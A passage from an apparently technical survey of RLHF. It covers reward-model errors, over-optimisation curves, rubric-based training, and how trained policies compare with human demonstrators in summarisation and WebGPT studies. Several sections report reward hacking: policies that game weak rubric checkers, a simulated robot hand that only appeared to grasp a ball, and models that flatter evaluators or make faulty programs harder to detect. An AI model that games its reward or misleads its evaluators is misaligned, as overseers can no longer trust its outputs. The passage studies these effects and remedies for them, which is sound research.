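Together these give J(π̂) ≥ J(π_best) − 2ε. The policy therefore beats the average demonstration whenever the demonstrations score, on average, more than 2ε below the best policy.

In the four-summary example, the best policy always writes D and averages 4, while the demonstrators average 1.1. This gap of 2.9 is wide enough to tolerate a crude reward model, since any ε below 1.45 guarantees that the trained policy beats the demonstrators. With errors of 1.4, the reward model might score C at 3.4 instead of 2 and D at 2.6 instead of 4. The policy would then always write C and average 2, which is half the best possible score but still above 1.1.

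Only score differences within a prompt matter, so we can shift each prompt's scores to minimise ε. With a KL penalty, the same proof applies to the penalised objective, but there is less room for error. At β = 1, the ideal policy beats the reference by only 0.69 on that objective, so the guarantee holds only if ε is below 0.34.

Brown and colleagues prove a version for tasks with many steps, such as video games. They assume that r̂ is a weighted sum of features of the current situation, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward t steps away count γ^t times as much as an immediate one. If ε is the largest error in any situation and J_D is the demonstrations' average return, the learned policy is certain to beat the average demonstration when

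J(π_best) − J_D > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

An error of ε at every step adds up to ε · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). This total can count twice, because the learned reward can underrate the best policy and overrate the learned one. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, the demonstrators must fall more than 2 points short of the best policy for the learned policy to be guaranteed to beat them.

The remaining term, ε_Φ, covers imperfect optimisation. It is the largest difference, across all features, between the discounted totals that the best policy and the learned policy accumulate. If the learned policy maximises r̂, the proof works without this term, because no other policy can have a higher weighted sum of features. That leaves the 2ε condition multiplied by the effective number of steps.

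### Why a small average error is not enough

Training fits r̂ to comparisons of sampled responses, which keeps its errors small on average over similar responses but does not limit the largest error. Most possible responses are unlike any in the data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also warn that errors in r̂ can grow without limit even if training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss perfectly. For instance, if labellers all prefer the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, however wide it already is.

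Suppose π_ref can write a fifth summary of the beach post, E, that is fluent but invents a happy ending to the date. E is worth 0, and π_ref writes it one time in a thousand (taking 0.1 percentage points from A's probability, which is also worth 0). Labellers have never seen E, and the reward model scores it 6. The average error over π_ref's responses is 0.006 points, but the largest error is 6, so the 2ε condition guarantees nothing.

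### Selection by a noisy judge

The 2ε condition is sufficient for a gain but far from necessary. Suppose that over π_ref's responses to a prompt, r̂ and r* have a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, each scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

r* = ρ · r̂ + √(1 − ρ²) · z

where z is normal noise independent of r̂. Choosing a response by its learned reward gives no information about z, which therefore averages zero among the chosen responses. The gain in true quality is exactly ρ times the gain in r̂, and so ρ times what a perfect reward would achieve. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove this for best-of-N, and the argument holds for any policy that reweights responses by r̂ alone.

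Best-of-16 sampling with a perfect reward raises average quality by 1.77 standard deviations. When the learned reward has a correlation of ρ = 0.5 with true quality, the gain is 0.88. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so no error bound ε exists here, but any positive correlation still lets a policy that starts as a perfect imitator beat the average demonstration.

A poor judge needs many more samples to match a perfect one. If its scores have correlation ρ with true quality, matching a perfect judge that picks from N samples takes roughly N^(1/ρ²) samples when N is large. For N = 16 and ρ = 0.5, this formula gives 65,536, but the exact number is a little under 3,000. Reddy M and Karmakar point out that the formula badly overstates the number needed at small N.

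Their experiments also show that real judges fit the model only loosely. One learned judge of short computer programs had a correlation of about 0.50 with the programs' true performance. At N = 4,096, it achieved only 32% as much as selecting by running the programs. Some language-model judges had a correlation of just 0.12 but achieved 74% at N = 32, because they identified the best candidates well even though their scores tracked quality poorly overall.

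### Why quality can fall

In the normal model, more optimisation always helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this kind of noise cannot explain quality that rises and then falls, so the errors must have some other structure.

One possibility is that overrated responses tend to be bad. Write e = r̂ − r* for the error, and let π̂ now be the optimal policy for r̂ with the KL penalty. It is proportional to π_ref · exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β), so it is the ideal policy π* with every response reweighted by exp(e/β). Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the quality this costs, which can be written as

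J(π*) − J(π̂) = −Cov_π*( r*, v ), where v = exp(e/β) / E_π*[ exp(e/β) ]

The loss is large if the responses with high v are much worse than the ideal policy's usual output, as E is. E's six-point error multiplies its odds by 403 at β = 1 and by about 160,000 at β = 0.5.

| β | K (nats) | Share of E | Average learned reward | Average true quality | True quality with a perfect reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
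| Reference policy | 0 | 0.1% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1% | 1.78 | 1.72 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6% | 2.85 | 2.47 | 2.63 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 50% | 4.88 | 1.91 | 3.77 |
| 0.25 | 6.8 | 98% | 5.97 | 0.07 | 4.00 |

Quality peaks at about 2.7, near β = 0.75, then collapses as β decreases further, even though the learned reward keeps rising. The weight on an overrated response grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the gap as growing this way too, but that loss cannot exceed the range of r*.

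If the errors are independent of quality under π_ref, the covariance is zero and π̂ is exactly as good as π* at the same β. But its KL from π_ref is larger, because it also shifts probability towards outputs with favourable errors. In the normal model its KL is 1/ρ² times as large, which is why the gain for a given K is only ρ times the ideal.

Independent errors with a heavy tail can still make best-of-N worse as N grows. Suppose quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the reward model is right except that it overrates one response in a thousand, at random, by 10 standard deviations. Best-of-16 gains 1.74 standard deviations and best-of-100 gains 2.27. Best-of-1,000 gains only 1.37, because it usually has at least one overrated candidate and picks it, whatever its quality.

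Quality can also fall because optimisation leads to unfamiliar outputs. Suppose r̂ is simply a response's length ℓ, in standard deviations from the usual length, and true quality is ℓ − 0.2ℓ², so extra length helps up to a point. If ℓ is normal under π_ref, the two have a correlation of 0.96, which would make r̂ look excellent in any test on ordinary responses. The optimal policy with a budget of K nats raises the average length by √(2K) without changing its spread, so its gain in quality is

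√(2K) − 0.4 · K

The gain peaks at 1.25 when K is 3.1 nats, returns to zero at 12.5 nats and is negative after that. Gao and colleagues report that optimised policies wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better.

### The 2022 over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure such curves systematically. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of r*. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and used those labels to train smaller reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the policy's outputs with the gold model.

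The gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d = √K, it fitted these formulas:

best-of-N: gain = d · (α − η · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (α − η · log d)

The constants α and η differ between the two methods and between reward models. The best-of-N formula has the same shape as the one in the length example and peaks at d = α/(2η), while the reinforcement-learning formula peaks at d = exp(α/η − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

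Larger reward models had a smaller η, so quality fell later and more gradually. More comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its quality peaked at almost the same K. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

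The gold model gave perfectly consistent labels, and the curves do not measure any difference between what labellers approve of and what is good. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation study had already found the decline with human evaluators, so it was not an artefact of the synthetic set-up. The decline can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

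### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min{ log M, K } )

In their theoretical model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. They prove that no method can gain more than

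σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The K part is the square-root ceiling from the ideal case. The other part comes from counting the responses that the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The best of n normal draws is at most σ · √(2 log n) above the mean. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

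If p is 1%, OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons give a data limit of about 3.8 standard deviations, and any budget beyond 7.2 nats brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only 15%. Nobody knows p in practice, but whatever it is, the rule for setting the budget, K ≈ log(pM), justifies about 2.3 more nats for each tenfold increase in comparisons.

In this theory, a budget that is too large brings no extra benefit but does no harm. The learned reward is the average true quality given the comparisons, so any policy's expected learned reward equals its expected true quality. It would give summary E an average score because nothing is known about E, whereas an ordinary reward model is not guaranteed to do so.

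To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then selected among N responses to each of 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold score at any N. For the smallest model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

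A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and for the smallest model the difference was not significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence for strongly diminishing returns than for the exact formula. The theory also assumes that comparing two responses reveals nothing about any third, whereas reward models work because they generalise through shared features. The upper bound is thus less restrictive than it looks, and the fit to real reward models is better evidence. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human labellers or trained policies.

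### Why accuracy among the best outputs matters most

Reward models with the same overall accuracy can lead to very different policies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why with a simplified model in which true quality is a response's rank under π_ref, from 0 to 1. The reward model may put responses in the wrong order, r̂ = f(r*), but its scores are spread over the same range in the same way. They prove that K then depends only on β, and that the optimised policy's average quality is

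∫ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / ( β · (exp(1/β) − 1) ), with u running from 0 to 1

Here f⁻¹(u) is the true quality of the responses that the reward model ranks at u. Their weight grows exponentially with u. At β = 0.1, where K is 1.3 nats, the policy puts 63% of its probability on the top-scoring tenth of responses and less than 0.01% on the bottom tenth.

Suppose one reward model reverses the order of the best half of responses and another reverses the worst half. Each ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. At β = 0.1, the policy trained on the first averages 0.60 and the one trained on the second averages 0.90, the same as with a perfect reward. With more optimisation, the first policy falls to 0.50, no better than π_ref. Zhang and colleagues calculate that ranking only the top 10% correctly is enough to come close to the optimum at moderate K.

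π_ref seldom produces excellent responses, so ordinary comparisons contain few of them. Zhang and colleagues used examples from stronger models to improve rubrics. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, such as whether a medical answer recommends urgent imaging. A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.

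GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric from the prompt alone. It then refined the rubric by looking for differences between two responses, either two good ones from a weaker Gemini model or two great ones from a stronger Gemini model. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of rubrics. The table shows how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences, counting ties as errors, and how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to health questions over those of a stronger Qwen model.

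| Rubric | Accuracy on stronger responses | Accuracy on weaker responses | Win rate on health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

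A single great pair improved accuracy mainly on the stronger responses, and the win rate also rose. In longer training runs, policies trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained on the most refined rubrics declined later. Accuracy on the best responses cannot fully explain the win rate, though, because the last row has the highest win rate but not the highest accuracy on those responses.

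In the same experiment, plain imitation of the stronger Gemini model won 25.8% of the time on health questions. Reinforcement learning did worse than that with the unrefined rubrics and clearly better with the best ones. Whether optimisation beat imitation therefore depended on the quality of the reward. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so any bias it had would look like an improvement.

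### How policies gamed rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak model (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking its responses against rubrics. To test for reward hacking, they had three leading models from different companies check the same responses against the same rubrics.

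Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training checker newly counted as satisfied and calculated the weighted share that all three outside judges rejected. With the weak checker, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong checker, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The checkers wrongly gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, never made the required claim, or only addressed the right general topic.

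The two policies diverged in the same way on HealthBench, an outside benchmark. The policy trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong checker was still improving when training ended.

A strong checker did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three outside judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

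Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so the policy learned to write long answers with many claims. The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. No people took part in the comparisons, so the judges without rubrics may also have been biased.

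### Random and systematic judging errors

Errors in r̂ also come from the labellers, and their effect depends heavily on whether the mistakes are random. Suppose labellers press the wrong button one time in five, regardless of the responses. An 88% majority becomes 73%, so a two-point lead in reward looks like a one-point lead. Every gap in r̂ shrinks, but the order stays the same, and a lower β can make up for most of the shrinkage. In one test, Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to contradict 33.6% of the gold model's preferences, and the peak still grew with M in much the same way.

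Systematic errors become part of the learned reward. If labellers consistently add half a point for every ten extra words, the reward model learns that bonus and the policy learns to write longer responses.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several sources of judging error. Tired or hurried labellers make careless mistakes, which better working conditions can reduce. Mistakes can also be correlated across labellers, for instance because they share a misconception or the instructions push them towards evasive answers. Some tasks are too hard to judge even with plenty of time. In one experiment the paper cites, people checking summaries without a time limit missed more than half of the critical errors.

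Finally, an output can mislead its evaluators. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to move between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Language models can flatter evaluators by agreeing with their opinions. Casper and colleagues note that models also do this before RLHF and that RLHF sometimes amplifies it, though how much of the behaviour RLHF causes is unclear.

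In a programming task studied by Wen and colleagues, training raised human evaluators' approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed correctness, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. On problems where both the original and the trained model were wrong, evaluators accepted the trained model's program 18.3 percentage points more often. Its programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and the faulty ones often passed the evaluators' own tests.

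In the question-answering task, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The faulty inputs that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found affected these results, which makes them weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is free of that fault, but its reward was the rule based on two easy tests, which was about as shallow as the evaluators' checks. The newer rubric experiments show the same pattern with language models in place of people.

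### What each remedy fixes

Limiting K keeps the policy close to responses like those in the comparisons, where r̂ is more reliable. In the five-summary example, stopping at 1 nat avoids almost all the damage from E. But a KL limit does not make r̂ more accurate. If π_ref already writes padded answers often and labellers like them, the policy can become much more padded within a small KL budget. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping, because policies at the same K had the same quality with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

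A developer cannot use r̂ to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful signal in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the rubric. In training with the weak checker, this gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores.

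Averaging an ensemble of reward models reduces the errors they do not share. If ten models each overrate a different rare summary by 6 points, the average overrates each one by only 0.6. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as the number of models n grows, the policy's quality approaches that of a policy trained on the models' common average, and the difference shrinks like 1/√n. The ensemble removes the problem if that common average equals r*, but if all the models overrate E, their average does too, and the policy converges on writing E. Shared errors are likely because developers usually train the models from the same language model and on the same labels.

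Fresh labels correct errors in outputs, such as E, that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that their formula applies anew in each round and that the distances d add up. Dividing the same total distance into k rounds adds η · d · log k to the gain. At the peak of a single round the gain is η · d, so dividing that distance into four rounds would multiply the gain by 1 + log 4, or about 2.4. They did not test this, and the formula must fail for very short rounds.

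Reddy M and Karmakar compared a fixed reward model with an updated one in a small programming experiment using GRPO. With the fixed model, true performance fell by 90% while the learned reward rose. When they refitted the same kind of model during training, using the true results for 10% of the outputs, performance ended six times as high as with the fixed model. Refitting on true results also worked better than refitting on the same number of labels from a language-model judge.

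New comparisons from the same labellers repeat their systematic errors, so fixing those errors requires better judges or judges with assistance. Correcting one known bias is not enough to stop over-optimisation. Adding a length correction to DPO changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but over-optimisation continued and may have become worse.

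## Measured comparisons between trained models and human demonstrations

We cannot predict from theory whether optimising an imperfect reward will still improve on the demonstrations, because nobody knows in advance how large the reward's errors are or where they occur. Only a few experiments test this directly. The useful ones compare a model's output with what a person wrote for the same prompt, and try to rule out simpler explanations for any gain, such as longer answers or careless demonstrators.

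### The 2020 summarisation study

The first clear case is OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues wanted summaries of fewer than 48 tokens that would convey a post faithfully to someone who could not read it, and they designed the labelling around that standard. Labellers first wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean, without having seen the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who knew the story would miss. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's work came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement, give feedback and dismiss the weakest performers. Labellers agreed with each other on 72% of the training comparisons.

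About 28,000 of the 64,832 comparisons paired a model's summary with the one written by the Reddit post's author, so the reward model's training data included direct evidence of where the demonstrations fell short.

In the final evaluation, labellers preferred the summaries of an RLHF policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit authors' summaries 61% of the time. The figure was about 70% for the RLHF policy with 6.7 billion parameters, but only 43% for a supervised model ten times as large as the smaller policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 61% and 43% figures imply that the smaller RLHF policy would beat the supervised model in about two-thirds of direct comparisons.

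Length explains some of the RLHF policies' advantage. They had learned to write summaries close to the upper length limit, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from the identity of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of the two summaries' lengths. They then set the ratio to one to estimate the win rate at equal lengths. The larger policy's win rate fell to about 65%, and length accounted for about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. The correction may be too harsh, since the extra information in a longer summary is part of what makes it better.

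Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy got the top mark for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the Reddit authors and 20% for the supervised model of the same size. The supervised model scored close to the Reddit authors, as expected of a model trained to imitate them. The RLHF policy improved on the supervised model in coverage, accuracy and coherence, with the largest gain in coverage.

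The win rates show that the policy's outputs usually beat the demonstrations written for the same prompts. The share of outputs given top marks suggests that the policy also beats the average demonstration, although this share is not an average score. The seven-point scale cannot show whether the policy beats the best demonstration. All the models generated text at temperature zero, so the voting effect of low-temperature sampling cannot explain why the RLHF policies beat the supervised ones.

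The judges came from the same group of labellers whose choices had trained the reward model, so any bias they shared would have helped the policy. The main safeguard against this was comparison with the researchers' own judgements, which matched the labellers' 73% of the time in this evaluation.

A smaller test in the study supports the idea that comparisons carry information that the demonstrations lack. Labellers compared pairs of summaries written by the RLHF policies. In at most half of the pairs, they preferred the summary to which the supervised model assigned the higher probability. The reward models picked the preferred summary 62% of the time. Among summaries this good, the learned reward still indicated quality, but likelihood under the supervised model no longer did.

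The gain disappeared when optimisation went too far. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, with different values of β, and had labellers compare the results with the Reddit summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for the policies fell further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the summaries got worse as the predictions rose. One of these policies was 250 nats from π_ref, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

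The larger RLHF policy also summarised news articles, which it had never trained on. Its summaries received an average rating of 5.25 out of 7, compared with 4.41 for the supervised model trained on the same Reddit posts and 5.54 for the human summaries. But its summaries were little more than half as long as the human ones. At similar lengths, its ratings nearly matched those of T5, the model trained by imitation whose summaries were rated higher than the human ones.

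### What the Reddit comparison leaves open

The Reddit authors' summaries were easy to beat because they were written for readers who had the full post in front of them, whereas the labellers judged how well each summary would serve someone who didn't. Nobody had told the authors about that standard or paid them to meet it. The sample of posts was also narrow, with about two-thirds concerning relationships.

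The study also lacks a baseline trained on demonstrations that cost as much to collect as the comparisons. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of paid work. If the labellers had spent those hours writing good summaries, an SFT model trained on them might have done much better than 43%. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say the experiment would have been too expensive. Their result therefore shows that RLHF can beat the demonstrations a model learned from, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of labellers' time than writing them.

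### WebGPT and its demonstrators

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) compared models with human demonstrators more fairly than the previous year's study. The researchers trained GPT-3 models to answer questions using a text-based web browser. The models could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, and then had to write an answer supported by those quotations. The demonstrators did the same task with a graphical version of the same browser. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons.

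Their best model, with 175 billion parameters, learned from the demonstrations by SFT and then used best-of-64 to answer each question. Labellers preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win.

In this comparison, the model beat the matched demonstrations by a small margin, but the people who wrote them knew what the judges wanted. The instructions for writing answers and for comparing them stressed very similar criteria. The model's and the humans' answers both included references and had a similar style, which made it harder to guess which was the model's. As in the summarisation study, the judges followed the procedure that had produced the reward model's training data.

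The same model beat the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the model's references and hired new evaluators, who received minimal instructions. In Bradley-Terry terms, the model led the Reddit answers by 0.80 points and the demonstrators by only 0.24. Different evaluators judged the two comparisons, so the margins are not strictly comparable, but much of the model's lead over Reddit may be due to the Reddit answers being weaker than the demonstrations.

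Best-of-64 was also responsible for more of the success than reinforcement learning. Compared with the SFT model, the best-of-64 model won 68% of the time, while a policy trained with PPO on the same reward won 58%. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit. The researchers did not report how the SFT and PPO policies fared against the demonstrators, but the Bradley-Terry model gives a rough estimate:

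| Policy | Lead over SFT | Implied lead over demonstrators | Implied win rate against demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | −0.51 | 37% |
| PPO | 0.32 | −0.19 | 45% |
| Best-of-64 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 56% (measured) |

On this estimate, the PPO policy would have done slightly worse than the demonstrators. About two-thirds of the gain from best-of-64 was needed to match them, and only the remaining third took the model past them.

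Nakano and colleagues give several reasons why best-of-64 might have done better than PPO. It uses more computation for each answer, and it can visit many more websites and judge afterwards which were useful. The reward model was also trained mostly on outputs from SFT and best-of-N policies, so it may have been less reliable on PPO outputs.

Tuning the SFT baseline's number of training passes and sampling temperature closed much of the gap that the researchers had first seen between SFT and reinforcement learning. With a poorly tuned baseline, it would be easy to mistake such a gap for the benefit of a reward.

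If the reward model were perfect and evaluators always recognised the better answer, they would prefer the best of 64 samples to a fresh sample 64 times out of 65, or about 98% of the time. They actually preferred it 68% of the time, because the reward model made mistakes and evaluators disagreed with each other.

Nakano and colleagues report that the model's answers were about as accurate as the demonstrators', so its advantage must have come mostly from other qualities, such as coherence or usefulness. They also warn that their procedure encourages the model to pick references that labellers will find convincing, even if those references do not represent the evidence fairly. On TruthfulQA, which uses questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true, but only 54% were both true and informative, which was below human performance.

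### Parity with commissioned summaries

*WebGPT* changed both the task and the demonstrators. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) kept the Reddit posts but hired experienced annotators to write an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens for each one. Evaluators preferred these summaries to the Reddit authors' own summaries 72% of the time.

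OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy beat Reddit summaries at almost the same rate. The evaluators and test posts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the policy had reached the standard of a careful paid writer without clearly exceeding it.

For each of the 5,000 training posts, one annotator wrote a summary, compared two model-written summaries, and described the most important flaw in a third. The researchers could therefore test demonstrations, comparisons and written criticism on the same posts. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 used the criticism to rewrite the flawed summary five times, then picked the version that seemed to address the criticism best. The researchers then trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to imitate the chosen versions. Separately, they trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it for best-of-64 sampling.

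| Method | Win rate against commissioned summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 without further training | 22.5% |
| SFT on the instruction-tuned model's summaries | 27.3% |
| SFT on the commissioned summaries | 28.9% |
| SFT on the summaries revised after criticism | 31.3% |
| SFT on the revised summaries, then best-of-64 | 50.8% |

The standard error of the final figure is 1.9 points, so the best model's summaries were not measurably better or worse than the commissioned summaries, which are the matched demonstrations. Human evaluators ranked the summaries and could declare ties. The last row comes from a separate evaluation with different competing summaries, so comparisons between it and the other rows are approximate.

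If the model trained on the commissioned summaries had imitated them perfectly, it would have won half of its comparisons against them, but it won only 28.9%. The better demonstrations set a higher standard for an imitator, and training on 5,000 of them was not enough to reach it. Sampling at temperature one probably lowered the win rate further, since OpenAI had found that its summarisation models did best at very low temperature.

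Imitating the revised summaries worked slightly better than imitating the commissioned ones, even though the commissioned summaries were generally of higher quality. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that text written by a language model is easier for another language model to imitate, and they found that the loss was lower on the revised summaries.

The reward model made the largest difference. Using it to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction-tuned model (best-of-64), with no further training of that model, beat every method that used SFT alone. Comparisons on these posts were therefore more useful than demonstrations on the same posts, at least for a developer willing to generate 64 summaries and keep one. Best-of-64 also used more computation per answer, since an SFT model generates only one summary.

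Length may again have played a part, since evaluators evidently liked longer summaries even within the 48-token limit. Choosing the longest of the five revisions beat choosing one at random 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the best method in which a model judged the revisions.

### How far careful demonstrations can go

Reward optimisation may improve much less on carefully written demonstrations than on those from Reddit, which may have been easy to beat. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA, a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, using ordinary SFT on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, with no preference data. Evaluators judged LIMA's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

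LIMA shows that a strong pretrained model needs few demonstrations to become a good assistant. It does not show that reward optimisation adds little, because the models it was compared with had different pretraining. Zhou and colleagues also did not compare LIMA with the people who wrote its demonstrations.

Meta first trained Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a modest number of careful annotations. The SFT model's responses received learned rewards far above those of a model that had not trained on the annotations, and close to those of the later RLHF versions. Meta's developers also found that the SFT model's responses were often competitive with the annotators' own. In theory, a good imitator should roughly match its demonstrators, so this result shows where reward optimisation began for Llama 2, but not how far it could go.

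A sceptic can also argue that RLHF mostly repairs the drift caused by exposure bias. If so, RLHF could improve greatly on SFT but little or not at all on the people who wrote the examples, especially now that developers work hard to remove poor demonstrations.

The estimates for *WebGPT* support part of this argument, since most of the gain from best-of-64 only brought the model level with the demonstrators. But correcting drift alone cannot take a policy past 50% against matched demonstrations, and OpenAI's models exceeded 50% in both studies. A drift-free imitator sampled at low temperature might also have done so by favouring the choices most common among the demonstrators, but neither study had one to test. In the summarisation study, an SFT model did not pass 50% even at temperature zero and with ten times as many parameters.

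### Demonstrations and preferences at equal budgets

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) tested how a developer with a fixed data budget should divide it between demonstrations and comparisons. The study covered more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Each run split a budget of up to 20,000 examples between SFT on demonstrations and preference training on comparisons, with the share of demonstrations ranging from all to none. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics, and the main experiments used DPO for preference training.

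With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best mix contained a larger share of preference examples. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

Removing demonstrations altogether worked badly, especially in mathematics. The untrained base model often answered with a single word or phrase and no working, so preference training had little step-by-step reasoning to reinforce. Using less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first fixed this and raised performance by 15 to 20% on benchmarks such as GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. As in Qu's experiments with strings of digits, a few examples were enough to enable the model to produce the right kind of answer.

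The main experiments treated demonstrations and preference labels as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated mathematics data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. At those prices, the same money buys about twice as many preference labels, which strengthens the case for using them.

However, this work only partly supplies the baseline missing from the 2020 study. For summarisation, the demonstrations were still summaries Reddit users wrote of their own posts, while the preferences came from OpenAI's trained labellers. There were equal numbers of each, but people had put much more care into the preferences. For mathematics and instruction following, both kinds of data were synthetic, so the comparison was more balanced but involved no human demonstrators. The experiments therefore support collecting mostly preferences when the budget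 is large, but they don't establish how a policy trained that way would compare with expert writers.

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal dollar cost. Synthetic data gave high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. Human data needed a budget roughly a hundred times larger to match it on helpfulness, and did not match it on summarisation at any budget tested.

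Banerjee and colleagues also found that one widely used source of human preferences did much worse than another, even after they restricted the subject matter and removed duplicates. The 2020 study's result may therefore have depended heavily on its hands-on training of labellers. With cheaper or less careful comparisons, the same method might not have beaten even the Reddit summaries.

### Current models against professionals

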